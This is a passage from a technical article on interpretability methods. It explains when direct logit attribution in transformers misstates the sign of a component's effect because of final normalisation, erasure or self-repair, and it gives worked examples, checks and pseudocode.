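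The intervals are wide for an experiment with about half a million token positions, which suggests that the error varies a lot between heads. Rushing and Nanda saw such variation in the last layer of the same model. Zero-ablating one head changed the scale sharply, but zero-ablating another changed it no more than other kinds of ablation did.

Subtracting the exact direct effect from D gives the error for a single head and token:

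D − exact direct effect = (s/s' − 1)(L − D)

If removing the head shortens the residual stream and L is larger than D, the error is positive. D therefore usually overstates how much a head helps a token with a high logit.

Baroni and colleagues do not mention centring the logits in their description of this experiment. If they used raw logits, the 49% partly reflects shifts that all tokens share. Centring could make the figure larger or smaller, because it changes both the error and the effect that the error is divided by.

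The result also applies only to removal, not to comparisons with a head's average output.

### From the size of the error to the sign

An average error of 49% can occur with almost any number of wrong signs. If ten heads each have an exact direct effect of +1 and a D of +1.5, the error is 50% and every sign is right. If instead one head has a value of +10 on both measures and the other nine each have an exact direct effect of −0.5 and a D of +0.3, the error is still about 50%, but nine of the ten signs are wrong.

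When D and the exact direct effect have opposite signs, the error is larger than the effect itself. In the second example, the nine heads are each off by 0.8, although their effects are only 0.5 in size. Each reversed case therefore adds more to the total error than to the total effect. Since the total error in GPT-2 Small is 49% of the total effect, reversed cases must account for less than half of the total effect. They could still be a majority of cases if their effects are small.

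Baroni and colleagues found no consistent proportion between the errors and the effects, so they averaged the two separately. These averages also don't imply that each head's D is off by about half.

Rushing and Nanda observed in other models that most heads have a substantial direct effect on only a few tokens. If GPT-2 Small is similar, the average effect is larger than the effect of a typical head on a typical token, and an error of half that average could easily exceed a typical score. But a head that writes a short vector changes the scale very little, so its error is probably small. We can't calculate the rate of wrong signs from the 49% without the joint distribution of errors and scores.

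### A reversal in Pythia-160M

Rushing and Nanda had found direct evidence of sign reversals a year earlier. They ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M and plotted the change in the correct token's logit against the head's D, token by token. This model runs attention and MLP in parallel, so only the final normalisation could make the change differ from D. With zero ablation, the correct token's centred logit sometimes rose even though D was positive.

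This head is number 10 in its layer according to the paper's text, but number 0 according to the figure's caption. The caption may be right, since an appendix plots the length of the residual stream for head 0 under the same ablations. In that plot, zero ablation shortened the stream by around 5%. For a token with a centred logit of 10, this would give any positive D below 0.5 the wrong sign, so the reversals are about what the formula predicts.

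Rushing and Nanda chose the head because it illustrated their point well, and they do not report how many tokens showed a reversal. Their plot shows that normalisation alone can reverse the sign of D in a trained model on ordinary text, but it is not evidence that this is common.

They also chose head 2 in the same layer as a clear example, and for this head they measured the scale itself. They ablated it on 1 million tokens from the Pile and kept the 2% of tokens on which the head had the highest D. The next table shows how often the scale shrank.

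| What replaced the head's output | Share of tokens on which the scale shrank |
|---|---|
| Zero | 100% |
| The head's average output | 98.75% |
| The head's output on unrelated text | 90.66% |

A smaller scale makes the threshold positive for any token with a positive logit. So on nearly all of these tokens, a positive D overstated the head's effect. It also had the wrong sign if the scale shrank enough, but these percentages do not measure how much the scale shrank.

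The shares are probably lower on ordinary tokens, because selecting tokens by D favours those where the head's output aligns with the residual stream.

Replacing the output with zero changes the scale the most of the three ablations, which is partly why Rushing and Nanda advise against it. But an ordinary D also uses zero as its baseline, so an analyst who follows their advice and still reports an ordinary D is using one baseline for the ablation and another for D.

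### The 30% estimate

Rushing and Nanda also estimated how much of a head's effect normalisation offsets on average, across several models. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the change in the correct logit. They then subtracted the changes in D of that head and of all later heads and MLP layers. They attributed the remainder to the final normalisation and divided it by the head's original D. On the 2% of tokens with the highest D for each head, this ratio averaged around 30% in many layers.

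Rushing and Nanda capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 before averaging. Without the cap, tokens where a head's D is near zero would produce enormous ratios that dominate the average. But the cap makes the 30% ambiguous. Normalisation might offset 30% of D on every token, or all of D on 30% of tokens and nothing on the rest. Rushing and Nanda mention the second possibility and advise treating the figure as evidence that the effect exists rather than as a precise estimate.

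The second possibility would mean many wrong signs, because a head has a negative effect at any token where normalisation more than offsets its D. However, such tokens can make up at most 30% of the total in a layer with that average. Each counts as 100% after capping, and no other token can count as less than zero, so a larger share would push the average above 30%.

The actual share may be much lower, since ordinary values can produce a 30% offset without any reversal. For example, if a head has a D of +0.5 for a token with a logit of 8, its replacement has a D of zero, and s/s' is 1.02, then normalisation offsets 0.02 × 7.5 = 0.15, or 30% of D. The head still raises the logit by 0.35.

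For heads before the last layer, the remainder also differs from the error in D. The ablation changes the outputs of later layers, and those changes affect the final scale too. The exact direct effect holds those outputs fixed.

The paper calculates its 30% as a share of the head's D, but describes it in the introduction and discussion as a share of self-repair, the total amount by which the rest of the model makes up for the ablation. These shares can differ a lot. If a head's D is 0.5, the rest of the model makes up for 0.3, and normalisation supplies 0.15 of that 0.3, then normalisation accounts for 30% of D but half of the self-repair.

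### Smaller effects in newer models

Chlenski and colleagues found much smaller normalisation effects in Llama 3.1-8B and in four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model a passage with a true-or-false question about it, then reran the model with one sentence of the prompt deleted at a time. They split the resulting change in the log-odds of "true" against "false" into a direct term and a term caused by normalisation. The normalisation term was 6.0% to 16.2% as large as the direct term, depending on the model. Among the models with at least 3 billion parameters, this percentage showed no clear trend with model size.

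This more reassuring result is not directly comparable with the 49%, because the two experiments change the residual stream in different ways. Deleting a head's output leaves every other output in place and usually makes the stream shorter. Deleting a sentence changes the outputs of components throughout the model and produces the complete residual stream of another ordinary run, which can be longer or shorter than the original. The normalisation term therefore opposed the direct term in only about half of cases, and Chlenski and colleagues conclude that it is unlikely to bias their results in a particular direction. With single heads and high logits, the bias is mostly in one direction.

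The denominators also differ, because the direct term combines the changes in every component's output, whereas Baroni and colleagues compare the error with the effect of one head. Comparing two answers also limits the normalisation term, since their log-odds stayed between −10 and 10 in Llama 3.1-8B.

The normalisation term opposes the direct term in half of cases, but it reverses the sign only when it is also larger in magnitude. If the direct term is +1 and the normalisation term is −0.1, the total is still +0.9. A reversal is most likely when the direct term is close to zero. The direct term may be close to zero fairly often, since most deletions moved the normalised vector almost at right angles to the direction that separates the two answers.

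Ahmad and colleagues studied something closer to a single component: one late-layer neuron in each of three models. They replaced the neuron's activation on a statement with its activation on a matching statement of opposite truth value, which changed the final scale by less than 1%. The next table compares this result with the head in Pythia-160M by giving the size of the threshold that each change in scale would produce for a logit, or a lead over another token, of 10.

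| Intervention | Change in scale | Size of threshold when L = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a last-layer head to zero, Pythia-160M | about 5% | 0.5 |
| Swapping a neuron's activation, Gemma-2-9B | at most 0.94% | 0.09 |
| Swapping a neuron's activation, Qwen2.5-7B | at most 0.50% | 0.05 |
| Swapping a neuron's activation, Llama-3-8B | at most 0.28% | 0.03 |

The neuron in Gemma had too large an effect for its sign to be wrong. The right answer led by about 4.75 logits on average, so the threshold was only about 0.04. Compared with its activation on the matching statement, the neuron lowered that lead by 1.42 logits on true statements and by 0.72 on false ones.

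Ahmad and colleagues also checked whether rescaling could explain why these neurons contributed differently after an intervention on other, more important neurons. In six of their twelve comparisons, rescaling would have changed the contribution in the wrong direction. In the other six, it explained at most 4.5% of the change. They warn that this check does not apply to deletion, where the stream tends to shrink, and they freeze the scale as a control in that case.

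The first row of the table differs from the others in the model, the kind of component and the baseline. Any of these could explain the gap, so the table is not evidence that the error shrinks as models grow. A larger model has more heads, so each one may supply a smaller share of the stream, but some recent models have residual sinks, which can raise the threshold for any head that writes to the same dimension. Repeating the GPT-2 Small experiment on a recent model would settle the question, but no one seems to have published such a result.

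### The missing rate of reversals

There also seems to be no published figure for how often D and the exact direct effect have opposite signs, in GPT-2 or in any model from 2025 or 2026. Some recent work mentions the problem but doesn't measure it. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks attention heads by the dot product of their output with the difference between two tokens' unembedding rows. It warns that these scores may not add up to the true effect of an intervention, because the final normalisation and later layers can be nonlinear. It therefore tests the heads separately by setting their outputs to zero or replacing them with averages.

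*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports how often a different approximation gets the sign wrong. The paper studies sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's internal vector as a combination of many learned features, called latents, only a few of which are active at once. It splits the estimated effect of removing a latent into a term based on the latent's mean activation and a covariance term. Leaving out the covariance term gave the estimate the wrong sign in 26% of cases in GPT-2, 17% in Gemma-2-2B, 18% in Gemma-2-9B and 4% in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama figure is one case out of only 23.

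These percentages show that a method can get the sign wrong fairly often and still be useful for finding the largest effects. They cannot substitute for the missing rate, because the errors do not come from normalisation.

The missing rate would be easy to compute for heads, because Baroni and colleagues already calculated both D and the exact direct effect for every head in GPT-2 Small and would only need to compare the signs. The rate would be most useful broken down by the size of D. A single rate for all heads and tokens would mostly reflect the many scores close to zero, whose signs are the easiest to reverse and which are the least likely to appear in an explanation of the model.

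## When later layers undo or reverse the direct effect

The exact direct effect accounts for the change in normalisation scale but not for how later layers respond. Their response can give the total effect the opposite sign, even in a model without normalisation.

Suppose a head writes +1.0 for a token, and later layers read that output and write −1.3 in response. The head's total effect is −0.3. With the final scale held fixed, the scores with and without the head might look like this:

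| | D with the head | D without the head |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier components | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| Head | +1.0 | 0 |
| Later layers | −0.8 | +0.5 |
| Logit | 4.2 | 4.5 |

Each score is correct for its own run. But the head's +1.0 does not include the later layers' response to the head, and their −0.8 does not show the size of that response, because they would have scored +0.5 without the head. The response is the difference between −0.8 and +0.5, which is −1.3, and measuring it requires a second run with the head removed.

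If later layers cancel a fraction k of what the head writes, the total effect is (1 − k)D. The sign reverses only when k is greater than 1, as in this example, where k is 1.3. When k is between 0 and 1, D has the right sign but overstates the total effect.

A component can also have a large total effect when its D is near zero, because later layers can use information that doesn't itself point towards any candidate token. McGrath and colleagues found this in the early layers of their Chinchilla model, where ablations had large total effects but almost no direct effect. We can learn very little from the sign of D about what such a layer contributes to the prediction.

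### Erasure in a four-layer model

A transformer has far more neurons and head outputs than residual-stream dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that some components might clear what earlier ones wrote to free up space. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023), Janiak, Rager and colleagues found a clear case in GELU-4L, a GPT-2-style model with four layers, eight heads per layer and a 512-dimensional residual stream. In the process they call erasure, one component writes a vector, later components use it, and then another component reads it and writes its negative.

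They tracked a component's output c through the model by computing the ratio (x·c)/|c|² at each later point, where x is the residual stream at that point. A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means nothing is left along its direction. For head 2 in layer 0, the first layer, the median ratio over 300 samples of training text stayed near 1 until the end of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2 had written to the residual stream.

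Six of the eight heads in layer 2 (heads 2 to 7) consistently opposed the output of the layer-0 head. Together they removed a median of 90.7% of it. The interquartile range was 70.0% to 112.8%, so in at least a quarter of cases their opposing output was larger than the layer-0 head's original output.

The layer-0 head and the six heads could produce opposite outputs because both react to something earlier, so opposition alone doesn't establish erasure. To test for erasure, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the layer-0 head's output from the vectors that the six heads copy and transform, leaving their attention patterns unchanged. The six heads' opposition nearly vanished, and the ratio after layer 2's attention was 0.91 instead of 0.12. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on this path.

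Next they compared the layer-0 head's D with that of the six erasing heads at every position in 30 text samples, using the model's top prediction and its runner-up as the two tokens. For the erasing heads, they counted only the part of D that came from reading the layer-0 head's output. The two sets of values had a correlation of −0.70 and a slope of −0.61, so on average the six heads cancelled about 61% of the layer-0 head's apparent contribution to the logits. In the formula above, k was about 0.61, which is too small to reverse the sign.

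Janiak and colleagues also built prompts on which D would be misleading. They searched for tokens whose unembedding rows consistently line up with the layer-0 head's output, chose four, and wrote a prompt for each token that makes that token the model's top prediction.

| Prompt | Top prediction | Runner-up | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | bottom | top | 1.07 |
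| "I went to university at Michigan" | State | University | 1.89 |
| A Python class definition ending in "def" | double underscore | get | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | Church | church | 0.94 |

On these prompts, D attributes a significant part of the preference for the top prediction to the layer-0 head. The researchers then gave the head 300 random samples of unrelated text, and its D hardly changed. The head still seemed to promote "bottom" over "top" when its input had nothing to do with cupboards. When they did the same to the other highest-scoring heads, their scores changed a lot. The researchers conclude that the layer-0 head does not directly contribute to the four predictions.

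The prompts are weaker evidence about erasure than the earlier experiments. A head that writes nearly the same vector on any text would also have a constant D, whether or not later layers erased its output. Its score relative to its own average output would be close to zero. The prompt test measured the head's D, not the model's final logits, so it does not establish the sign of the head's total effect. Together, the experiments suggest that this effect is much smaller than D on most text, but they do not show how often it has the opposite sign. They cover only one head in one small model.

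### Neighbouring layers in larger models

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, 2026) looked for similar opposition in seven families of open models by comparing the outputs of every pair of layers over about 100,000 tokens. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's output tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, with an average cosine typically between −0.15 and −0.3. The outputs of layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or pointed in similar directions. The pattern was absent in GPT-2 and Phi, so studies of D in GPT-2 may understate how much of it later layers undo in other models.

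In a causal test, Patrawala and colleagues varied how much of a layer's output the next layer received, from none to double the normal amount. The next layer opposed that output almost in proportion to the amount it received. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer could write in the same direction as the missing output, especially early in the model.

They also calculated how the next layer responds to a small change along each of the directions in which a layer writes most strongly. The responses clustered around −1, where the next layer removes the change completely, and +0.5, where it adds half as much again. For a component that writes along a direction with a response near −1, k is close to 1, so a small difference in the response decides whether the remainder is positive or negative. The directions they examined account for only about 15% of the layer's output, so much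 of what a layer writes may last longer.

This correction is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. A score is therefore safer to trust for a head near the end of the model than for one in the middle. Patrawala and colleagues compared vectors, not logits, so their results don't show how often the sign reverses.

### Self-repair

Erasure happens in an ordinary run, whereas self-repair happens only when someone ablates a component. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy model in which a component adds x to the output. With erasure, a later component cancels this by writing −x, so the output is zero whether or not the first component is present. With self-repair, the later component writes x only when the first component is ablated, so the output is always x. In both cases D is x and the total effect is zero. But with self-repair the first component's contribution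 reaches the output, so D describes the ordinary run correctly.

"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports two ways that later layers in Chinchilla compensate when an earlier layer is ablated. McGrath et al. used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport a named person plays, and replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts. In one example, ablating the attention part of layer 18 caused the attention part of layer 20 to contribute more to the top prediction, which they called the Hydra effect. Several late MLP layers had been lowering the top prediction's logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

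At middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer with a D of +1 would therefore have a total effect of about +0.3. On average, compensation was incomplete at every layer after the thirteenth, so D still tended to have the right sign there.

Wang and colleagues had already seen backup heads in GPT-2 and suspected that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because their model was trained without dropout.

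Rushing and Nanda repeated the experiment with single heads and ordinary text, and got much less regular results. In Pythia-410M, the amount of repair for the same head varied widely from token to token. On some tokens the repair was larger than the head's original contribution, so the correct logit rose when they ablated a head with a positive D. These are real reversals of the total effect, although the final normalisation accounts for part of the repair. For one head in layer 20 with substantial D values, D did not clearly correlate with the change in the logit.

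Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair to what they call erasure neurons. Such a neuron has a negative D while the head is present and a less negative D after the head is ablated, which makes up for some of the loss. When they ablated a late head in Llama-7B on the 2% of tokens where its D was highest, the single most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the head's D in over 40% of cases.

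The most responsive neurons vary with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined. The model's last MLP layer as a whole usually had a positive D, even when its most responsive neuron had a negative one, so a score for the whole layer would hide the erasure.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues have since argued that much of it occurs because some later components always counteract a particular earlier signal, and ablation removes that signal. These components are not reacting to the damage.

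Their evidence comes from the true-or-false task, where one or two neurons carry just over half of the model's preference for the right answer. The researchers gradually moved these neurons towards the values they take on an opposite statement. The contributions of most later components changed along nearly straight lines, whereas a backup that switches on after a loss should have contributed the same amount for a while and then jumped. Lines fitted at three points predicted the contributions at two intermediate points with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model.

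Of the 81 later neurons and other output directions that the signal could reach, 52 opposed it, 16 reinforced it and 13 did not respond reliably. Ahmad and colleagues chose these directions because they were linked to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. In GPT-2 Small's circuit for choosing between two names, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

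If this account is right, the sign of a later component's contribution depends partly on what it is opposing. In Qwen2.5-7B, one late neuron's contribution to the right answer rose from −5.7 to +8.7 as the researchers pushed the important neurons far past their opposite values. It would therefore be correct to say that this neuron suppresses the right answer only when describing the intact model. The evidence for linear responses comes mainly from one task, and the responses levelled off under stronger interventions.

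Ablating one head at a time can miss backup heads, because they may do very little until another head is missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small first by the effect of removing each one alone, and then by how much each one's contribution grew after the three main name-copying heads were removed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the first ranking scored 0.60 at separating the eight known backup heads from the rest, and the second scored 0.94. A head with a negligible total effect in the intact model may therefore still strongly promote a token when other heads are absent.

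### Heads that suppress copied tokens

A negative D can also be correct. In GPT-2 Small, the two Negative Name Mover Heads that Wang and colleagues found, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, directly lower the logit for "Mary" when "Mary" is the right answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues explained in *Copy Suppression* (2023) what the layer-10 head does on ordinary web text. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" as the next word. The head attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

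To check this by intervention, they replaced the head's output with its average and examined the predictions that worsened most. In 80% of the cases they sampled, the head's behavior matched copy suppression, meaning that the model was already predicting a token from earlier in the text, the head attended strongly to that token, and the token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. Most of the head's effect on the loss came through its direct path to the logits, so later layers did not undo it.

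They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, which accounted for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions, measured by how far the predicted probabilities moved. The weights also support this account, since 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary are among the ten the head suppresses most when it attends to them.

The head's suppression of a token depends on earlier components having promoted that token, because the promotion affects where the head attends. By layer 10, the residual stream already contains the earlier components' predictions, and the head uses them to find the same tokens earlier in the text. In a simplified test of the weights, the head attended most strongly to the predicted token for 95.7% of the vocabulary. If no earlier component has predicted "Mary", the head should attend to "Mary" only weakly and suppress it little.

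So when McDougall and colleagues ablated the three main heads that copy "Mary" to the output, the negative heads subtracted less from its logit. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads. Backup heads also compensated, but in a different way:

| Type of head | Response when earlier heads promote "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | Response when someone ablates those earlier heads |
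|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends to "Mary" more | Lowers its logit | Lowers the logit less |
| Backup | Attends to "Mary" less | Raises its logit | Raises the logit more |

The name-copying heads' D therefore overstates their total effect, since part of what they add causes later layers to remove it. The negative heads' scores have the right sign, but that doesn't mean these heads generally work against correct answers. They do in this task because the copied name happens to be right. On ordinary text the copied token is often wrong, and the layer-10 head improves the model's predictions overall.

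The layer-10 head's total effect is also smaller than its D suggests. The negative head in layer 11 suppresses a token less when the layer-10 head has already lowered that token's logit, so removing the layer-10 head makes the layer-11 head suppress the token more. This offsets part of the lost suppression but doesn't reverse the sign of the total effect.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a more gradual version of this dependence in Pythia-410M. The researchers removed, one at a time, ten heads that retrieve tokens from earlier text. Copy suppression weakened as they did so and had almost disappeared by the tenth. They also cut only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to selected later heads. The suppression heads' contribution became more positive, which fits with them responding to the retrieval heads' output. The backup heads hardly changed, so their response must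 depend on something else.

### Plus and minus signs in larger models

Most of the evidence about individual heads comes from models with under a billion parameters. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) provides some for models with 14 to 72 billion. It is about "sign errors" in mathematics, where a model writes a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse. These errors are unrelated to the sign of D.

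The models calculated determinants of 4×4 matrices and solved integrals by parts. When a single wrong plus or minus made the answer incorrect, the researchers reran the model on the text up to that symbol. They computed each head's D for the symbol the model wrote against the opposite one, then ablated heads one at a time. In the next table, a negative change means ablating the head weakened the model's preference for the wrong symbol.

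| Model and head | Task | D | Change in the preference after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, layer 36, head 33 | Determinants | +2.89 | −0.46, then +0.01 in a repeat |
| Phi-4, layer 36, head 33 | Integrals | +3.99 | −0.23, then −0.04 in a repeat |
| Mistral-Small-24B, layer 38, head 7 | Integrals | +0.87 | −0.05 |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 60, head 5 | Integrals | about 0 | −1.01, then −0.45 on new problems |
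| Gemma-3-27B, layer 60, head 4 | Integrals | −0.01 | +1.36, then +0.51 on new problems |

The Phi-4 head had a larger D than any other head in the study or any MLP layer in Phi-4, yet ablating it did almost nothing. Normalisation alone probably does not explain this. The wrong symbol typically led by about 17.8 logits on the determinant problems, so rescaling could shrink an effect of 2.89 to 0.46 only if removing the head shortened the residual stream by about 14%, compared with the 5% that Rushing and Nanda saw for a head in Pythia-160M. Later layers probably compensate for most of the loss, but Agarwal and colleagues did not trace how.

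They did find that many layers in Phi-4 contribute to the same choice. Replacing the outputs of the fifteen MLP layers with the highest D by their averages lowered the wrong symbol's lead on determinants by only 1.34. On integrals it raised that lead by 2.23, so the total effect of these layers as a group was against the wrong symbol, even though they had the highest D in its favor. The evidence for this reversal is only suggestive, because the test used just 40 problems and averaging out so many layers at once may disrupt the model in other ways.

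In Gemma, head 5 supported the wrong symbol and head 4 opposed it, although neither had a measurable D. Their effects were about half as large on new problems but kept the same signs, and ablating control heads in the same way changed almost nothing. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the two heads act through later MLP layers. If the scores omit the extra normalisation that Gemma 3 applies to attention outputs, a head's D could look much smaller than it is, so this is worth confirming.

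## How to check a sign

D can mislead because of a coding mistake, an arbitrary zero point, the final normalisation or the response of later layers. Numbers saved from one forward pass per prompt are enough to check for the first three. Checking the response of later layers requires running the model again with the component altered, so it makes sense to do the other checks first and ablate only the components whose sign still matters.

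### Six checks, from cheapest to dearest

| Check | Extra cost | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add up D over all components and compare the total with the logit | Almost none | A forgotten component, a wrong gain | Wrong predictions about removal |
| 2. Centre the scores or use a logit difference | Almost none | A shift shared by all tokens | Effects on tokens outside the comparison |
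| 3. Compare the size of D with the size of (1 − s'/s)L | One vector length per component | Scores too small to trust | Whether a small score is actually wrong |
| 4. Subtract the component and normalise again | A few vector operations per component | Reversals by the final normalisation | Responses of later layers |
| 5. Count the signs over many prompts | One run per prompt | Averages that hide mixed signs | Prompts unlike the ones tested |
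| 6. Ablate the component in the running model | One run per component and prompt | Reversals by later layers | Which later part caused the reversal |

The pseudocode below scores token A against token B. For a LayerNorm model, first centre x, every component output c and every average output m.

```
u = gain * (W[A] - W[B])            # minus its own mean for LayerNorm
s = rms(x)
L = dot(u, x) / s

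# checks 1 and 2 (equal up to rounding)
assert sum over components of dot(u, c) / s == L
assert L + dot(W[A] - W[B], bias) == logit[A] - logit[B]

# checks 3 and 4
for each component c with average output m:
    for base in (0, m):
        y      = x - c + base
        score  = dot(u, c - base) / s          # this is D when base is 0
        limit  = abs(1 - rms(y) / s) * abs(L)
        effect = L - dot(u, y) / rms(y)
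        record sign(score), abs(score) > limit, sign(effect)

# check 5: repeat over prompts and count the signs
# check 6: rerun the model with c replaced by 0 or m, and compare L
```

The sum in check 1 is especially useful when code written for one model family is used on another. Gemma models, for example, store each gain minus 1, so code that multiplies by the stored number uses the wrong token direction. Gemma 2 also passes its logits through a function that limits their size, and the contributions add up to the logits before this function is applied.

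A rougher version of check 3 doesn't need s' at all. Removing c can't change the length of the stream by more than the length of c, so |1 − s'/s| is at most |c|/|x|. The sign of D is therefore right whenever |D| is greater than |L| times |c|/|x|. Cancelling the lengths turns this into a condition on angles:

|cos(u,c)| > |cos(u,x)|

In other words, D has the same sign as the exact direct effect whenever the component's output lies closer to the token direction, or to its opposite, than the whole residual stream does. In the three-dimensional model from earlier, the cosine with u is 0.96 for the MLP layer's output and 0.45 for the stream, so the MLP layer's sign can be trusted. The head's cosine is only 0.20, so the test doesn't settle its sign, which is in fact wrong. A sign that fails this test, or check 3 itself, may still be right, and check 4 is needed to settle it.

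Baroni and colleagues used the calculation in check 4 to find an average error of 49% in GPT-2 Small. In models that also normalise each sublayer's output, such as OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, the code has to subtract the head's output from the sublayer's raw output and recompute both normalisations.

The last MLP layer is a good place to test the code for checks 4 and 6. Only the final normalisation comes after that layer, so the two checks must give the same answer for its neurons, apart from rounding.

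### One head, worked through

Suppose a head has a D of +0.8 for token A and zero for a competing token B. The raw logits are 30 for A and 28 for B, and removing the head multiplies the scale by 0.97.

| Measured quantity | D | L | Threshold (1 − s'/s)L | Logit or lead after removal | Exact direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit of A | +0.8 | 30 | 0.90 | 30.10 | −0.10 |
| Raw logit of B | 0 | 28 | 0.84 | 28.87 | −0.87 |
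| A's lead over B | +0.8 | 2 | 0.06 | 1.24 | +0.76 |

For the raw logit, D is below the threshold and has the wrong sign. For the lead, D is far above the threshold and close to the exact effect of +0.76. Both exact effects are correct, because removing the head raises A's logit slightly but raises B's by much more. The head therefore favours A over B. Someone who skipped check 2 and went to check 4 would have found a sign reversal that is irrelevant to the choice between the two tokens.

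The rough test on lengths gives a similar answer. If the head's output is a tenth as long as the stream, the limit is 0.2 for the lead and 3 for the raw logit, so the +0.8 passes the test only for the lead.

Numerical precision also matters when an effect is as small as the one on A's raw logit. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32. Subtracting two logits near 30 in that format could turn a difference of 0.10 into zero or 0.125. Doing the last steps in 32-bit arithmetic avoids this.

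Next, suppose the head's average output would favour A over B by +1.1 at the original scale, and replacing the actual output with that average multiplies the scale by 0.99. The score relative to the average is −0.3, and the exact effect on the lead is about −0.32. These are negative, unlike the +0.76, because the head favours A, but by less than it does on average, and not because normalisation reversed the sign. This is why the pseudocode tries both baselines and compares each effect with a score measured from the same baseline.

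Repeating this on different prompts shows how stable the sign is. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* uses the bootstrap to get a range around the mean score. It draws a new sample from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the mean. It does this 1,000 times and keeps the middle 95% of the means. In its example of an unreliable head, the mean is 0.2, the range is −0.1 to 0.5, and the score is positive on 53% of prompts.

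Such a range is meaningful only if the prompts differ. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* gives no intervals for its conditions with a single fixed prompt, because rerunning the same input provides no information about other inputs. Recording the signs of D and the exact effect for each prompt also gives the rate of reversals, without extra model runs.

Check 6 then shows how later layers change the head's effect. If ablating the head in the running model lowered A's lead by only 0.2, later layers would be compensating for about 0.56 of the 0.76. If ablation raised A's lead, later layers would be reversing the sign of the head's effect.

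### Why an ablation with a frozen scale proves nothing about normalisation

Removing a head with the final scale frozen and all other outputs held fixed always lowers the logit by exactly D, however large the normalisation error is. This ablation can therefore check the code, but it can't show whether D predicts the effect of removal when the scale is free to change.

Ablating with a baseline of zero can measure four different things, depending on what else is free to change:

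| Outputs of later layers | Final scale | What the ablation measures |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | Frozen | D |
| Held fixed | Recomputed | Exact direct effect |
| Free to change | Frozen | Total effect without the change in the final scale |
| Free to change | Recomputed | Total effect |

Rushing and Nanda compared the top two rows to show that normalisation contributes to self-repair. When they froze the outputs of later components but let the scale change, the model recovered a significant part of the logit it had lost when everything was frozen.

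The circularity is easy to miss because "direct effect" has more than one meaning. Rushing and Nanda measure it at the original scale, which gives D. Baroni and colleagues measure it with the scale recomputed. A paper that reports close agreement between attribution and "the direct effect" may therefore have compared D with itself.

Rushing and Nanda advise either freezing LayerNorm or avoiding zero ablation. This makes sense for studying how later heads and MLP layers compensate for a loss, because it reduces a contribution that doesn't come from those layers. Neither option works for checking D, because freezing the final scale excludes the error being checked for, and ablating to an average instead of zero tests a different claim.

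A run with the scale frozen is still useful as a control for a run that recomputes it. For the head above, with all other outputs fixed, the change in scale accounts for −0.04 of the effect on the lead and −0.90 of the effect on the raw logit. Rushing and Nanda also suggest path patching, which alters a component's output only along chosen routes. Path patching with a zero baseline gives the exact direct effect if the only chosen route is the direct one to the final normalisation and the model recomputes s.

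### What TransformerLens folds, centres and freezes

TransformerLens can compute these quantities, but users need to know which one it returns. Its `fold_ln` option moves the gain and bias of each normalisation into the weights that follow, and `center_unembed` subtracts the average row of the unembedding. Neither option removes the division by s, so the model still computes a new scale on every run.

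The library's attribution function, `logit_attrs`, divides each component's output by the final scale saved from the original run and takes the dot product with the token direction. Given a second token as the incorrect answer, it returns the difference between the two scores. In both cases the result is D. Because the function doesn't compute a new scale, calling it again can't reveal a reversal. Check 4 therefore takes a few extra lines of code.

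Defaults can depend on the library's version and on how the user loads the model, so testing the loaded model is safer than relying on memory. If the average row of the unembedding is close to zero, the scores are centred over the vocabulary. If the scores add up to the logit, apart from the bias constant, the gain is in the right place. If doubling the vector passed to an attribution function exactly doubles the score, the scale is frozen.

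### How studies in 2026 checked their scores

Recent studies usually go straight from attribution to ablation in the running model. Ablation tests the total effect, which is often what the researchers care about, but it can't show which part of any disagreement with the attribution comes from normalisation.

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) tested negative scores in this way. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained an eight-layer transformer with eight heads per layer on step-by-step solutions to Sudoku puzzles. Nearly every token in its vocabulary places one digit in one cell, so the logits show which moves the model ranks highest. Direct logit attribution suggested that some heads in the middle layers each attend to one area of the grid and lower the logits of digits already present there.

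To test this, Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the outputs of three such heads with their averages over 1,280 held-out puzzles. They measured how the logits of illegal moves changed, both in the area each head specialises in and in a similar area where it does not.

| Head | Its area | Change in its own area | Change in the other area |
|---|---|---|---|
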